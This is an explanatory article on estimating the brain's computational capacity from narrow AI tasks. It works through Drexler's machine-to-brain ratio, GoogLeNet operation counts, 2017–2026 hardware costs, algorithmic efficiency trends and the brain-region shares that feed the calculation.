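# Comparing Computers with the Brain Through Narrow Tasks: The Ratios and Why Published Estimates Differ

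## How a narrow task yields a ratio of machine to brain capacity

People have tried to estimate how much computing the human brain does since at least the 1950s, mostly to judge when machines might match it. One method starts from a narrow task, a single skill such as naming the object in a photograph or writing down speech, at which machines have become about as good as people. Engineers can say how much arithmetic the machine does for the task, and neuroscientists can say, much more roughly, how much of the brain does comparable work. If a tenth of a computer did the work of a thousandth of a brain, the whole computer would have a hundredth of the brain's capacity. The published estimates imply anything from about 10^12 to about 10^20 operations per second for a whole brain. Because the calculation is so simple, the spread must come from the inputs.

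### What the machine side counts

The machine side of the ratio is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A gigaFLOP/s is 10^9 FLOP/s, a teraFLOP/s is 10^12, and a petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s) is 10^15.

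Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to store information and move it to the right place in time. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) says that arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) is often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling. He still counts FLOP/s, on the idealising assumption that memory and other resources are adequate.

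Most of the machine results in these comparisons come from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training finds good values for the weights by running the network on many examples. Inference is running the trained network on a new input. According to figures Carlsmith cites, an image classifier called ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. The narrow-task comparison uses the computation needed for inference.

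### A few facts about the brain

The usual count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in signalling, and about as many other cells. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only 16 billion of the neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles sight, hearing, language and much else. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a far smaller structure at the back of the head with a large role in coordinating movement. A region's share of the brain can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by volume or by number of neurons.

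The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than it seems. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, which shows only that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. He found one other study, of five elderly women, which gives 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because the full range of 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two, while estimates of brain computation differ by many factors of ten.

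A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical spike down a long fibre, the axon, to junctions with other cells called synapses. There, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarize the size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. Most of the estimates Carlsmith reviews for the number of synapses in the brain are between 10^14 and 10^15.

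The mechanistic method estimates the brain's computation directly by counting neurons, synapses and signals and assigning each an amount of computation. One estimate from 1989 multiplies 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. Researchers disagree about how much arithmetic a synapse operation represents. Someone who thinks the brain's work depends on fine chemical detail will assign it far more than someone who thinks a single weight is enough, and neuroscientists don't yet know enough to settle the question. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans* since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

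The narrow-task comparison is a version of the functional method, which estimates the computation of a whole brain by scaling up from a part whose function machines can already approximate. The method does not require a theory of how synapses work.

### Drexler's calculation

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the most explicit formula for the ratio. Most of the report argues that advanced AI could arrive as a broad collection of services, without requiring a single agent with its own goals. Section 40 is instead about whether a machine running at 1 PFLOP/s could exceed "the basic functional capacity of the human brain".

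Drexler begins with a machine that does some narrow task about as well as a person. He takes the computation it uses and the rate at which it works, and scales them to a human pace, such as ten images a second for vision or one sentence a second for translation. This is the task cost, C, in FLOP/s. Dividing C by the capacity of the reference machine turns it into a fraction:

f_PFLOP = C / (1 PFLOP/s)

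Then comes the brain share, f, which he calls the task-INA fraction and writes f_INA. It is the fraction of the brain's current activity that a neural system would need in order to do what the machine does. The machine-to-brain ratio is the quotient of the two:

R = f_INA / f_PFLOP

A value of R above 1 means that the machine exceeds the brain on this measure. f_PFLOP is called the "PFLOP-parity" fraction because it is the brain share at which machine and brain would be equal. Nobody knows the true f for any task, but one can still ask whether the smallest share one finds believable is larger than f_PFLOP. If it is, the machine exceeds the brain for every believable value, whatever the exact share turns out to be. Drexler offers his own guesses but invites readers to try theirs.

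INA stands for immediate neural activity, which Drexler describes as an informal measure of the brain activity potentially applicable to a task, in an abstract, information-processing sense. The denominator of f is everything the brain is doing at that moment, which may include seeing, moving, listening and thinking, not what it could do if every neuron fired at its maximum rate. The numerator is a hypothetical amount of neural work. A person who looks at a dog and says "dog" has also noticed how far away it is and whether it looks friendly, but the classifier has produced only a label, so f should cover only the neural work that producing the label would take.

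Drexler also excludes the formation of long-term memories from INA, on the ground that human and machine learning are currently organised in fundamentally different ways. People learn while they perform, whereas the networks in his comparison were already trained, and inference did not change their weights. Counting memory formation would compare a brain that performs and learns with a machine that only performs. The exclusion is conceptual, however, because Drexler gives no procedure for separating the activity that forms memories from other brain activity. Excluding memory formation also means that R does not measure what it would take for a machine to acquire the skill.

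The formula has two other forms, which make it easier to compare with other people's estimates. Suppose that C FLOP/s does the work of a share f of the brain, and that the rest of the brain would convert at the same rate. Then the brain-equivalent computation, the figure for the whole brain, is

B = C / f

and a machine of any capacity M has the ratio

R = M / B = M × f / C

Setting M to 1 PFLOP/s gives Drexler's version back.

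The estimate depends heavily on the supposition about the rest of the brain. Carlsmith trusts functional estimates less than mechanistic ones, for reasons that correspond to the parts of the formula. Fully replicating what the neural tissue does might take more computation than the existing program uses, so C may be too low. For the visual cortex, f is hard to determine because researchers are unsure what the tissue is doing. The retina may be unlike the brain as a whole, so even with exact values of C and f, dividing by f may apply the retina's ratio to regions where it doesn't hold.

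### An invented example

Suppose a program identifies birds from recordings of their song as accurately as a good birdwatcher. The program processes 50 recordings a second at 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the birdwatcher identifies one a second. To match the birdwatcher's pace, the program would need a fiftieth of that computation, so C is 10^12 FLOP/s and f_PFLOP is 10^12 / 10^15, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that the equivalent of the program's work takes 1% of the birdwatcher's current brain activity. Then B is 10^12 / 0.01, or 10^14 FLOP/s, and the 1 PFLOP/s machine has ten times the capacity of the brain. Other guesses about the share give other answers:

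| Brain share f | Whole brain, B = C / f | Ratio R for a 1 PFLOP/s machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 |
| 1% | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| 0.01% | 10^16 FLOP/s | 0.1 |

A tenfold error in f or C produces a tenfold error in the answer. The table also shows that the brain's estimated capacity gets smaller as the task's share of the brain gets larger, which many people find backwards at first. If a large part of the brain achieves only what a program achieves with little computation, then by this measure brain tissue does not do very much per gram.

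Drexler concludes from his tasks that "this ratio is ~10 or more", meaning that a 1 PFLOP/s machine probably has at least ten times the capacity of a brain. In an online discussion of his report, one reader took this to mean the opposite, that AI systems need 10 PFLOP/s or more to match one human brain. Another reader corrected this using the speech example, in which a millionth of the machine does what Drexler supposes a thousandth of the brain does, so the machine has a thousand times the brain's capacity. The mistaken reading puts the brain at 10^16 FLOP/s or more and the correct one at 10^14 or less, a factor of 100 apart.

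### Does it compare like with like?

Drexler argues that his method "compares apples to apples" because R is a ratio of two pure numbers, one found by dividing FLOP/s by FLOP/s and the other by dividing neural activity by neural activity. He treats both the brain and the AI software as black boxes, so he doesn't have to say how many logic operations equal the firing of a synapse, a comparison he considers dubious.

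This is true of the inputs to the calculation. If the brain turned out to have twice as many synapses as anatomists had thought, distributed in the same proportions, a mechanistic estimate would double but R would not change.

B is a figure in FLOP/s for a brain, so it implies a conversion rate between brain tissue and computation. In the birdsong example, 1% of 10^14 synapses is 10^12 synapses, and the program needs 10^12 FLOP/s, so the rate is one FLOP per second for each synapse. With 10^15 synapses, it would be a tenth of that. The mechanistic method assumes such a rate at the start, based on a view about what synapses do. Drexler's method infers one from a task that both systems perform. This seems a real advantage, because one can observe performance but can mostly only guess how much computation a spike represents. But the inference depends entirely on the claim that the program and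 the share f do the same work. Drexler concedes that no neural system performs the same task as a machine. He puts all of that mismatch into f, which makes it visible but does not reduce it.

Drexler says that because the ratios involve similar computers on similar tasks, they implicitly and approximately reflect limits such as memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor. That seems fair for bandwidth but is harder to accept for storage. A brain stores all its skills while using only a few of them, and a machine that did the same would need memory for the idle ones. The 2018 version of the machine behind Drexler's reference value had 256 gigabytes of memory on its processors, while the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whom Carlsmith cites, put the synaptic weights of his brain simulation at 10,000 terabytes. A machine that only had to match the brain's performance might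 need much less memory than a simulation. Still, R is a ratio of activity per second, so a machine could have an R of 100 and too little memory to store what a person knows.

B is best read as an amount of computation that would probably be enough for the brain's tasks if every part of the brain could be matched by software as good as the program that supplied C. B can therefore fall when a programmer finds a way to recognise birdsong with less computation, although nothing about brains has changed. Carlsmith compares this kind of estimate to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. The builder can try to work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the same job. That number isn't the minimum, since a better design might use fewer. Nor is it the number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel, a phrase with no clear meaning until someone says what the equivalence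 is for.

### The 1 PFLOP/s machine, then and now

Drexler chose 1 PFLOP/s because a laboratory could afford a machine of that capacity. In May 2017 NVIDIA announced a version of its DGX-1 computer with eight V100 chips that delivered 0.96 PFLOP/s and cost $149,000, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's first Volta-powered GPU sits in a $149k supercomputer* (2017). A high-end gaming card of that year delivered about 0.01 PFLOP/s, and Sunway TaihuLight, a leading supercomputer, delivered about 100 PFLOP/s.

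Even then, the figure depended on the kind of FLOP. The 960 teraFLOP/s are for deep-learning operations. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Ships First Volta-based DGX Systems* lists 240 teraFLOP/s for general work with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's 2018 datasheet rounds the higher figure up to 1 petaFLOP/s and lists a power requirement of 3,500 watts. R does not account for the difference in power use between this machine and a brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

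In 2026 one chip is as fast as those eight. NVIDIA lists its H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit deep-learning operations, but that figure is "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a network's weights. Without sparsity the figure halves, according to the documentation of the Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service. That leaves about 989 teraFLOP/s, almost exactly the speed of the old DGX-1.

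A new H100 costs about $31,000 in late 2026 and a complete eight-chip system about $285,000, according to estimates by CloudZero, a company that sells software for tracking computing costs. One PFLOP/s, including its share of the complete system, therefore costs about $36,000, roughly a quarter of the 2017 price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the actual rental rate in mid-October at $2.74 an hour, or about $66 a day, and the median advertised rate at $3.53 an hour. Rents have been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026.

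The research group Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's newer GB300 offers about 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 bought at the 2025 price of $26,000. If the full gain applied to 16-bit work, the chips for 1 PFLOP/s would cost about $11,000, excluding the server. These figures use peak performance from specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that performance on real workloads can differ substantially.

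NVIDIA advertises a much cheaper computer, the DGX Spark desktop, at 1 petaFLOP/s. Kampman (2026) reported in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* that it sells from $4,999. But that rating is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*. If sparsity doubles the rating, as it does for the H100, and we weight each operation by the number of bits it handles, as Epoch AI does, the DGX Spark has about an eighth of the capacity that Drexler had in mind.

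In 2017, $150,000 bought 1 PFLOP/s. In 2026 it buys about 4 PFLOP/s, at the price of a complete H100 system. Every R for a laboratory on that budget has therefore risen about fourfold without any new evidence about the brain. B does not depend on machine capacity or price, so it is safer for comparing estimates from different years.

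## Counting the computation a machine needs at human speed

C, the computation a machine needs to do the task at human speed, is much easier to find than the other unknown in the ratio. An image network does the same arithmetic on every picture, so anyone who knows its design can count the operations without running it. Multiplying that count by the number of pictures a person handles in a second gives C.

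Drexler's figure for vision comes from GoogLeNet, the network Google researchers used to win the 2014 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the task is to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes.

### One layer

GoogLeNet passes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels through layers, most of which are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The sum measures how strongly some pattern, such as an edge, appears at that spot. Each filter in a layer produces its own grid of sums, called a channel.

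The costliest layer in GoogLeNet receives 64 channels, each a grid of 56 by 56 numbers. It has 192 filters, and each filter covers a 3 by 3 patch of all 64 channels. One output number therefore takes 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 multiply-adds. Each filter produces 56 × 56 outputs, so the layer needs

56 × 56 × 192 × 576 ≈ 347 million multiply-adds

or 694 million FLOP at two FLOP each. The layer has only about 111,000 weights, but it uses each of them 3,136 times per picture. That reuse matters later, when the question is how fast a chip can fetch its data.

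### The whole network

Repeating this multiplication for every layer and adding the results gives the total. Each Inception module in the table below is a group of convolutions with different filter sizes, applied in parallel to the same input.

| Part of GoogLeNet | Output grid | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 118 million |
| Second and third convolutions | 56 × 56 | 360 million |
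| Two Inception modules | 28 × 28 | 432 million |
| Five Inception modules | 14 × 14 | 550 million |
| Two Inception modules | 7 × 7 | 122 million |
| Final layer, 1,000 class scores | none | 1 million |
| Total | | 1,583 million |

GoogLeNet's designers had set a budget of 1.5 billion multiply-adds, so the count is about right. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, lists 1.50 billion for its slightly different version. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used an automatic counting tool and got 2.00 billion.

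At ten images a second and two FLOP per multiply-add, 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image comes to 30 GFLOP/s. Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute gives about 10 GFLOP/s for the same network at the same rate, though he warns that he rounds vigorously. Both 15 billion multiply-adds and 30 billion FLOP round to 10 billion at the nearest power of ten, so we can't tell from his figure which he meant. Using 30 GFLOP/s raises f_PFLOP from 10^-5 to 3 × 10^-5 and reduces R to a third of what he reports for any given brain share.

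### Choices that move the figure

The most common error is a factor of two. PyTorch lists 1.50 under "GFLOPS", but the figure counts multiply-adds. Chip makers count each multiply-add as two operations. Each V100 chip in Drexler's reference machine can do about 60 trillion multiply-adds a second in its deep-learning units, which NVIDIA advertises as 120 teraFLOP/s. Comparing a task's multiply-adds with a chip's advertised FLOP/s makes the machine look twice as capable as it is.

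The choice of accuracy figure can change C by a much larger factor. When GoogLeNet processes each picture once, its five best guesses omit the right label about 10% of the time. The competition entry reduced this to 6.67% by averaging seven copies of the network over 144 croppings of each picture, which takes 1,008 passes. C has to be counted for the same run that produced the accuracy figure, so if the claim that the machine does as well as a person rests on the competition score, C has to include all 1,008 passes. It then rises to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 3% of the reference machine, and R falls a thousandfold.

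Zeros, by contrast, can reduce the computation needed, because multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum. GoogLeNet replaces negative results with zero after each convolution, but most chips do the multiplications anyway. NVIDIA's sparsity mode at most halves the computation, because it skips two weights in every four. Networks designed to leave whole sections idle can save far more. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and activates only a few for each input, which, according to research that Drexler cites, can increase a model's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation. The language model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), so an estimate of C from its total size would be 18 times too high.

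Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations. An H100 chip handles 8-bit numbers at twice the rate of 16-bit ones, and GoogLeNet loses no accuracy from the change. The low-precision version in Debian's *googlenet.py*, a copy of PyTorch's code, labels 69.83% of test pictures correctly, against 69.78% for the original. Using the chip's 8-bit speed for M instead of its 16-bit speed therefore doubles R. Strictly speaking, these operations are not FLOP, because they use whole numbers.

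The computation a convolution needs also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so a picture twice as wide and twice as high needs four times as much, and one of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels needs 20 times as much as the pictures GoogLeNet takes. Drexler lists field of view, resolution and frame rate among the differences between machine and human vision that one could in principle quantify, but he does not adjust for them.

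The human rate is also a choice. People move their eyes about three times a second, which would put C at 9 GFLOP/s. Film runs at 24 frames a second, which would put C at 72 GFLOP/s. A person naming objects aloud manages about one a second, which would put C at only 3 GFLOP/s. The right rate depends on what the brain share, f, includes. If f covers visual areas that work continuously, the rate should be how fast those areas process what the eye sees, regardless of how fast a person can speak.

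Apart from the 1,008 passes, each of these choices changes C or R by a factor of two to about twenty. Their effects can compound, but some raise R and others lower it.

### Peak speed, memory and bandwidth

The machine's capacity M is its peak speed, which it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every cycle. At that speed, the 1 PFLOP/s machine would classify about 330,000 pictures a second with GoogLeNet. Real programs are slower. Training a large model typically runs at between a third and a half of peak, and using that speed for M would lower R by a factor of two or three.

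How well a program uses its hardware can matter more than how many operations it performs. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which entrants cut the cost of training an image network to a fixed accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The arithmetic needed to reach that accuracy had fallen only tenfold in about four years. The rest of the saving came from cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of the chips.

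One could avoid much of this difficulty by running the program and timing it. If a machine processes 100,000 pictures a second, then processing ten a second takes a ten-thousandth of its capacity, and this calculation doesn't require deciding what counts as a FLOP. But the result would depend on how well someone had tuned the program for that machine.

Chips usually fall short of peak because data arrive too slowly. A V100 can do 120 trillion operations a second but can read only about 0.9 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it has to perform about 130 operations for each byte it reads to stay busy. This is easy with GoogLeNet, whose 6.6 million weights take up 13 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. It performs 3 billion FLOP with them on a single picture, or about 230 for each byte of weights.

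A language model that writes for one user uses the chip much less efficiently. It uses each weight once per token, for a single multiply-add, so it does about one operation for every byte it reads. At that rate, the V100 would run at less than 1% of its peak. Companies get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. This restores the machine's total output but doesn't speed up any one user's text. A brain serves only one person, so an R of 100 may mean that a machine could do the work of a hundred brains side by side, but not do one brain's work a hundred times faster.

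Carlsmith assumes such problems don't arise, so he warns that his figures can't show which actual computers could match a person. He also rules out absurdly large memories, because with unlimited storage a program could keep a table of the right response to every possible input and do almost no arithmetic.

Too little memory increases the computation a machine needs. Izhikevich had to regenerate the anatomy of his brain simulation at every time step because he lacked the memory to store it. Adam Marblestone, one of Carlsmith's advisers, told him that the standard design of computers might also add significant overhead, because most computers separate long-term memory from computation, while the brain keeps them in the same place.

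For a whole brain, storage could matter more than everything else in this section. If a network needed one weight for each of 10^14 synapses, and each weight took one byte, it would take 1,250 H100s to hold the network, since each has 80 gigabytes of memory. Together they would perform more than 10^18 operations a second. If the brain's work needed 10^15, that would be over a thousand times more than required. Nobody knows whether a program as able as a person would need that many weights, but if it did, R would be a poor guide to the machine's cost.

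### The same task gets cheaper

Programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of less arithmetic. Hernandez and Brown measured this for image networks by fixing an accuracy and finding the network that reached it with the least arithmetic. In 2017 ShuffleNet matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, with an eighteenth of the arithmetic per image. EfficientNet-B0 matched a more accurate network, ResNet-50, with a tenth of the arithmetic after three and a half years. On these figures, the arithmetic needed to run an image network at a given accuracy halved every 13 to 15 months.

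Progress may have slowed since. *GhostNetV3* (2024) presents a compact network that labels 79.1% of the test pictures correctly with about 0.27 billion multiply-adds. In 2019, EfficientNet-B1 needed 0.70 billion for the same accuracy, which implies a halving time of about three and a half years. This is weak evidence because it compares only two networks.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the rate also depends on the target accuracy. Progress looks small when the target is easy, because old networks can reach it with little computation, but it can look almost limitless when the target is hard, because an old network might need an arbitrarily large amount. They calculate that the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate by a factor of around ten.

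Later networks matched GoogLeNet with far less computation. By 2018 a version of ShuffleNet did slightly better than a single pass of GoogLeNet with a fifth of the arithmetic. By 2019 EfficientNet-B0 could roughly match GoogLeNet's competition entry, which averaged 1,008 passes, with about a four-thousandth of the arithmetic. Averaging many passes is a wasteful way to gain accuracy, so the second figure overstates the newer network's advantage, though the count is correct. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid picking a target by fitting a statistical model to accuracy, computation, data and date across many networks. They find that the computation needed for training halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

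For language models, the best recent evidence comes from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so their prices stay close to the cost of running them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain, from better software, was about threefold a year.

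In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) takes from this work his main estimate of how fast the efficiency of running models improves, 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). That is a halving time of about seven months. He cautions that the estimate rests on a small set of open models over a short period.

Most other estimates concern training, and they are often higher. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses 231 models and finds that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of sixfold a year for modern models. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is higher again, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year, though the author says it could easily change. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress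 Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. It tracks the least training computation that has sufficed for each level of capability. The table converts the main estimates to a common unit.

| Estimate | Computation for | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Running image networks, to 2019 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
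| *GhostNetV3* against EfficientNet-B1 | Running image networks, 2019–2024 | 1.2 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image networks | 2.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running language models, 2024–2025 | about 3 times |
| Epoch AI, from 231 models | Training language models | 2.8 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Training language models | about 10 times |
| MIRI | Training language models | about 60 times |

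Only the rows about running a model bear directly on C. The training estimates may conflict with them less than they seem to. By a rule of thumb that Gundlach and colleagues use, the computation needed to run a language model grows with the square root of the computation used to train it, because developers train larger models on more data. A tenfold fall in the computation needed for training would then go with a fall of √10, or about 3.2 times, in the computation needed for running. This is almost exactly the fall estimated from prices, but the error bars are so wide that the agreement could be luck.

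Developers can also lower C by training a small model for longer than usual, or by training it to imitate a larger one. The small model can then match one that takes more computation to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training computation can reduce the computation needed to run a model by a factor of about ten. This reduction raises R, but the narrow-task comparison leaves out the extra training computation.

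The language-model rates may not apply to small programs for narrow tasks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the training gains came from changes that help at large scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At the largest scales, the total gain is a factor of thousands. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, it might be just 20-fold over a decade, less than the gain from hardware.

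### What this does to the ratio

Every such fall in C raises R by the same factor, even though the machine and the brain are unchanged. Suppose GoogLeNet's task takes 0.1% of the brain's activity. GoogLeNet, at ten images a second, gives an estimate of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain and an R of about 33. The 2018 ShuffleNet gives an estimate of 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an R of about 160.

At Tadepalli's rate, R would grow about 350-fold in five years on an unchanged machine. Better hardware would also raise R, but more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, software and hardware improvements together would raise R almost fivefold a year, with software contributing about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

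A ratio therefore needs a date and the name of a program. A better program can only lower C, which would strengthen Drexler's argument over time, but it may also lower f, so an old ratio is not necessarily a lower bound. Drexler's guess at f for vision relies on a resemblance between what image networks compute and what the visual cortex computes. A compact network may produce the same labels while skipping some of that computation, and the share of the brain that does the equivalent work may then be smaller too.

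All of this holds for a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because those models were larger and generated more text before answering. Someone who recalculated R each year from the newest model, without adjusting f for the harder work it does, could find that the ratio fell even though the cost of any given task was also falling.

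## Estimating the share of the brain that does the same work

An engineer can count C from a network's design. Nobody has the design of a brain, so estimates of f rest on anatomy and a good deal of judgement. They usually multiply two numbers. One, r, is the share of the brain that belongs to the region handling the skill. The other, a, is the share of that region's activity that the machine's narrow task would need:

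f = r × a

If the visual cortex makes up 10% of the brain (r), and labelling pictures takes 1% of what the visual cortex does (a), f is 0.1%. Anatomists can measure r once they agree on what to measure, but there is much less evidence about a.

### Neurons, mass or energy

The cerebellum shows how much r depends on the measure. The shares below come from the study of four male brains that produced the figure of 86 billion neurons. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, lists the cell counts in *Distribution of neurons in adult brain* and the masses in a companion entry.

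| Part of the brain | Neurons | Other cells | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 19% | 71.9% | 81.8% |
| Cerebellum | 80.2% | 19% | 10.3% |
| Everything else | 0.8% | 9.1% | 7.8% |

The cortex's mass includes its white matter, the bundles of axons that connect one region with another. Its grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of its neurons, makes up 42% of the brain's mass.

A gram of cerebellum has more than 30 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex, white matter included. The cortex's share of the brain is therefore about four times as large by mass as by neurons. For a typical piece of cortex, measuring f by mass instead of by neurons makes it about four times as large and the whole-brain estimate B about a quarter as large.

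The cerebellum looks small on other measures. Carlsmith puts it at about 10% of the brain's volume and less than 10% of its energy use. He infers the energy figure from the cerebellum's weight and from evidence that the cortex uses more energy per gram. He suspects that the cerebellum's share of synapses is low too, because most of its neurons are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses each.

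Neuron count seems the least suitable of these measures because f is a share of activity. It gives a granule cell the same weight as a cortical neuron that receives far more signals. Synapse count or energy use would be closer to what f describes, but both are harder to measure for a single region of cortex. Carlsmith uses neuron counts and Drexler uses cortical volumes, so they start from different values of r even before considering what the tissue does.

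One could also leave out the cerebellum, which would multiply every cortical region's share of the neurons by five. Some reports on the few people who live without a cerebellum describe their intelligence as mildly affected or unaffected, but others describe severe impairments. Carlsmith keeps the cerebellum in because a whole-brain figure should cover everything a brain can do, and neurosurgery and calligraphy may well depend on the cerebellum. *Small but Mighty*, a review of misconceptions about the cerebellum, argues that it contributes to thought as well as movement, partly on the grounds that its outer parts expanded during evolution along with the association regions of the cortex.

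### The visual and auditory cortex

The most useful neuron count for the cortex itself comes from *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, 2013), a study of the right half of one 65-year-old woman's cortex. The researchers cut it into 101 slices, turned the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, and counted the neurons in samples. The rear 29 slices, which they call occipital and which contain most of the visual cortex, held 33.3% of the neurons in only 22.9% of the grey matter.

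Multiplying these figures by the cortex's share of the brain gives a rough estimate of r for vision. The same calculation for the temporal cortex, which contains the auditory cortex, gives an upper limit on r for hearing.

| Region | Share of the brain's neurons | Share of its mass, grey matter only | Share of its mass, with white matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital cortex | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| Temporal cortex | 2% | 6% | 11% |

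The last column assumes that each region has white matter in proportion to its grey matter.

Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute puts the visual cortex at about 20% of the brain in one passage and at more than 10% in another. Based on the table, both figures seem defensible, depending on whether one counts the white matter. The visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons would be about 6%. The occipital slices only approximate the visual cortex, because Ribeiro and colleagues drew the boundary where the density of neurons changed, and some visual areas lie further forward.

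For speech, Drexler supposes that the relevant auditory and semantic cortex is probably more than 1% of the brain. This looks safe if the share is measured by mass. If it is measured by neurons, reaching 1% would take about half of the temporal cortex, which does much besides hearing, although some of the cortex that deals with meaning lies elsewhere.

Many comparisons use a smaller region, the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Even its neuron count is uncertain. Carlsmith starts from a 1995 estimate of 140 million neurons per hemisphere, which gives V1 about 0.3% of the brain's neurons. Two later counts in chimpanzees imply totals of 675 million and about 1.4 billion across both hemispheres, and the human cortex is larger, so he allows for up to 3%.

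The number of neurons in V1 can also be estimated from its surface area. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* takes human V1 to be 1,470 square millimetres in area and 2.5 millimetres deep, with 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. This gives about 550 million neurons, or 1.1 billion across both hemispheres if the area is for only one, which seems likely from other measurements. But the density comes from chimpanzees, monkeys and mice. Ribeiro and colleagues found only about 58,000 neurons per milligram in human V1, and a milligram of brain takes up roughly a cubic millimetre. At that density, V1 would have a little over 400 million neurons across both hemispheres.

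The size of visual areas also varies between people. *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity* measured the part of V1 that serves the central eight degrees of vision, which is a little under half of V1. In 29 people, the area of this part ranged from 832 to 1,776 square millimetres per hemisphere, while the area of the whole cortex varied by only 50%. *Visual field map size constrains working memory precision* found the same twofold range for V1 in 24 people, and more than an eightfold range for some visual maps further forward in the brain.

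Shares from other animals do not help much in estimating the human share. According to *A simpler primate brain*, V1 covers 20% of the neocortex in marmosets and 10% in macaques, while the human measurements imply 2% or 3%.

Despite these problems, r can be estimated roughly. Plausible values for the visual cortex as a whole run from about 6% to 20%, a factor of about three. For V1 by neuron count, they span a factor of ten.

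### What else the region is doing

The harder problem is that a region does many things at once. Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought it inaccurate to assign each patch of cortex its own job, as an older view in neuroscience did, with edges in V1 and colours and curves further along. If each patch did have its own job, one could find the patch that does the machine's job and measure it. Caltech neuroscientist Markus Meister, one of the experts, doubts that attempts to give each region a role will succeed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), he argues that regions are massively interconnected and that signals injected into one part of the brain turn up in many others. He makes an exception for the retina, where nearly all the information flows one way.

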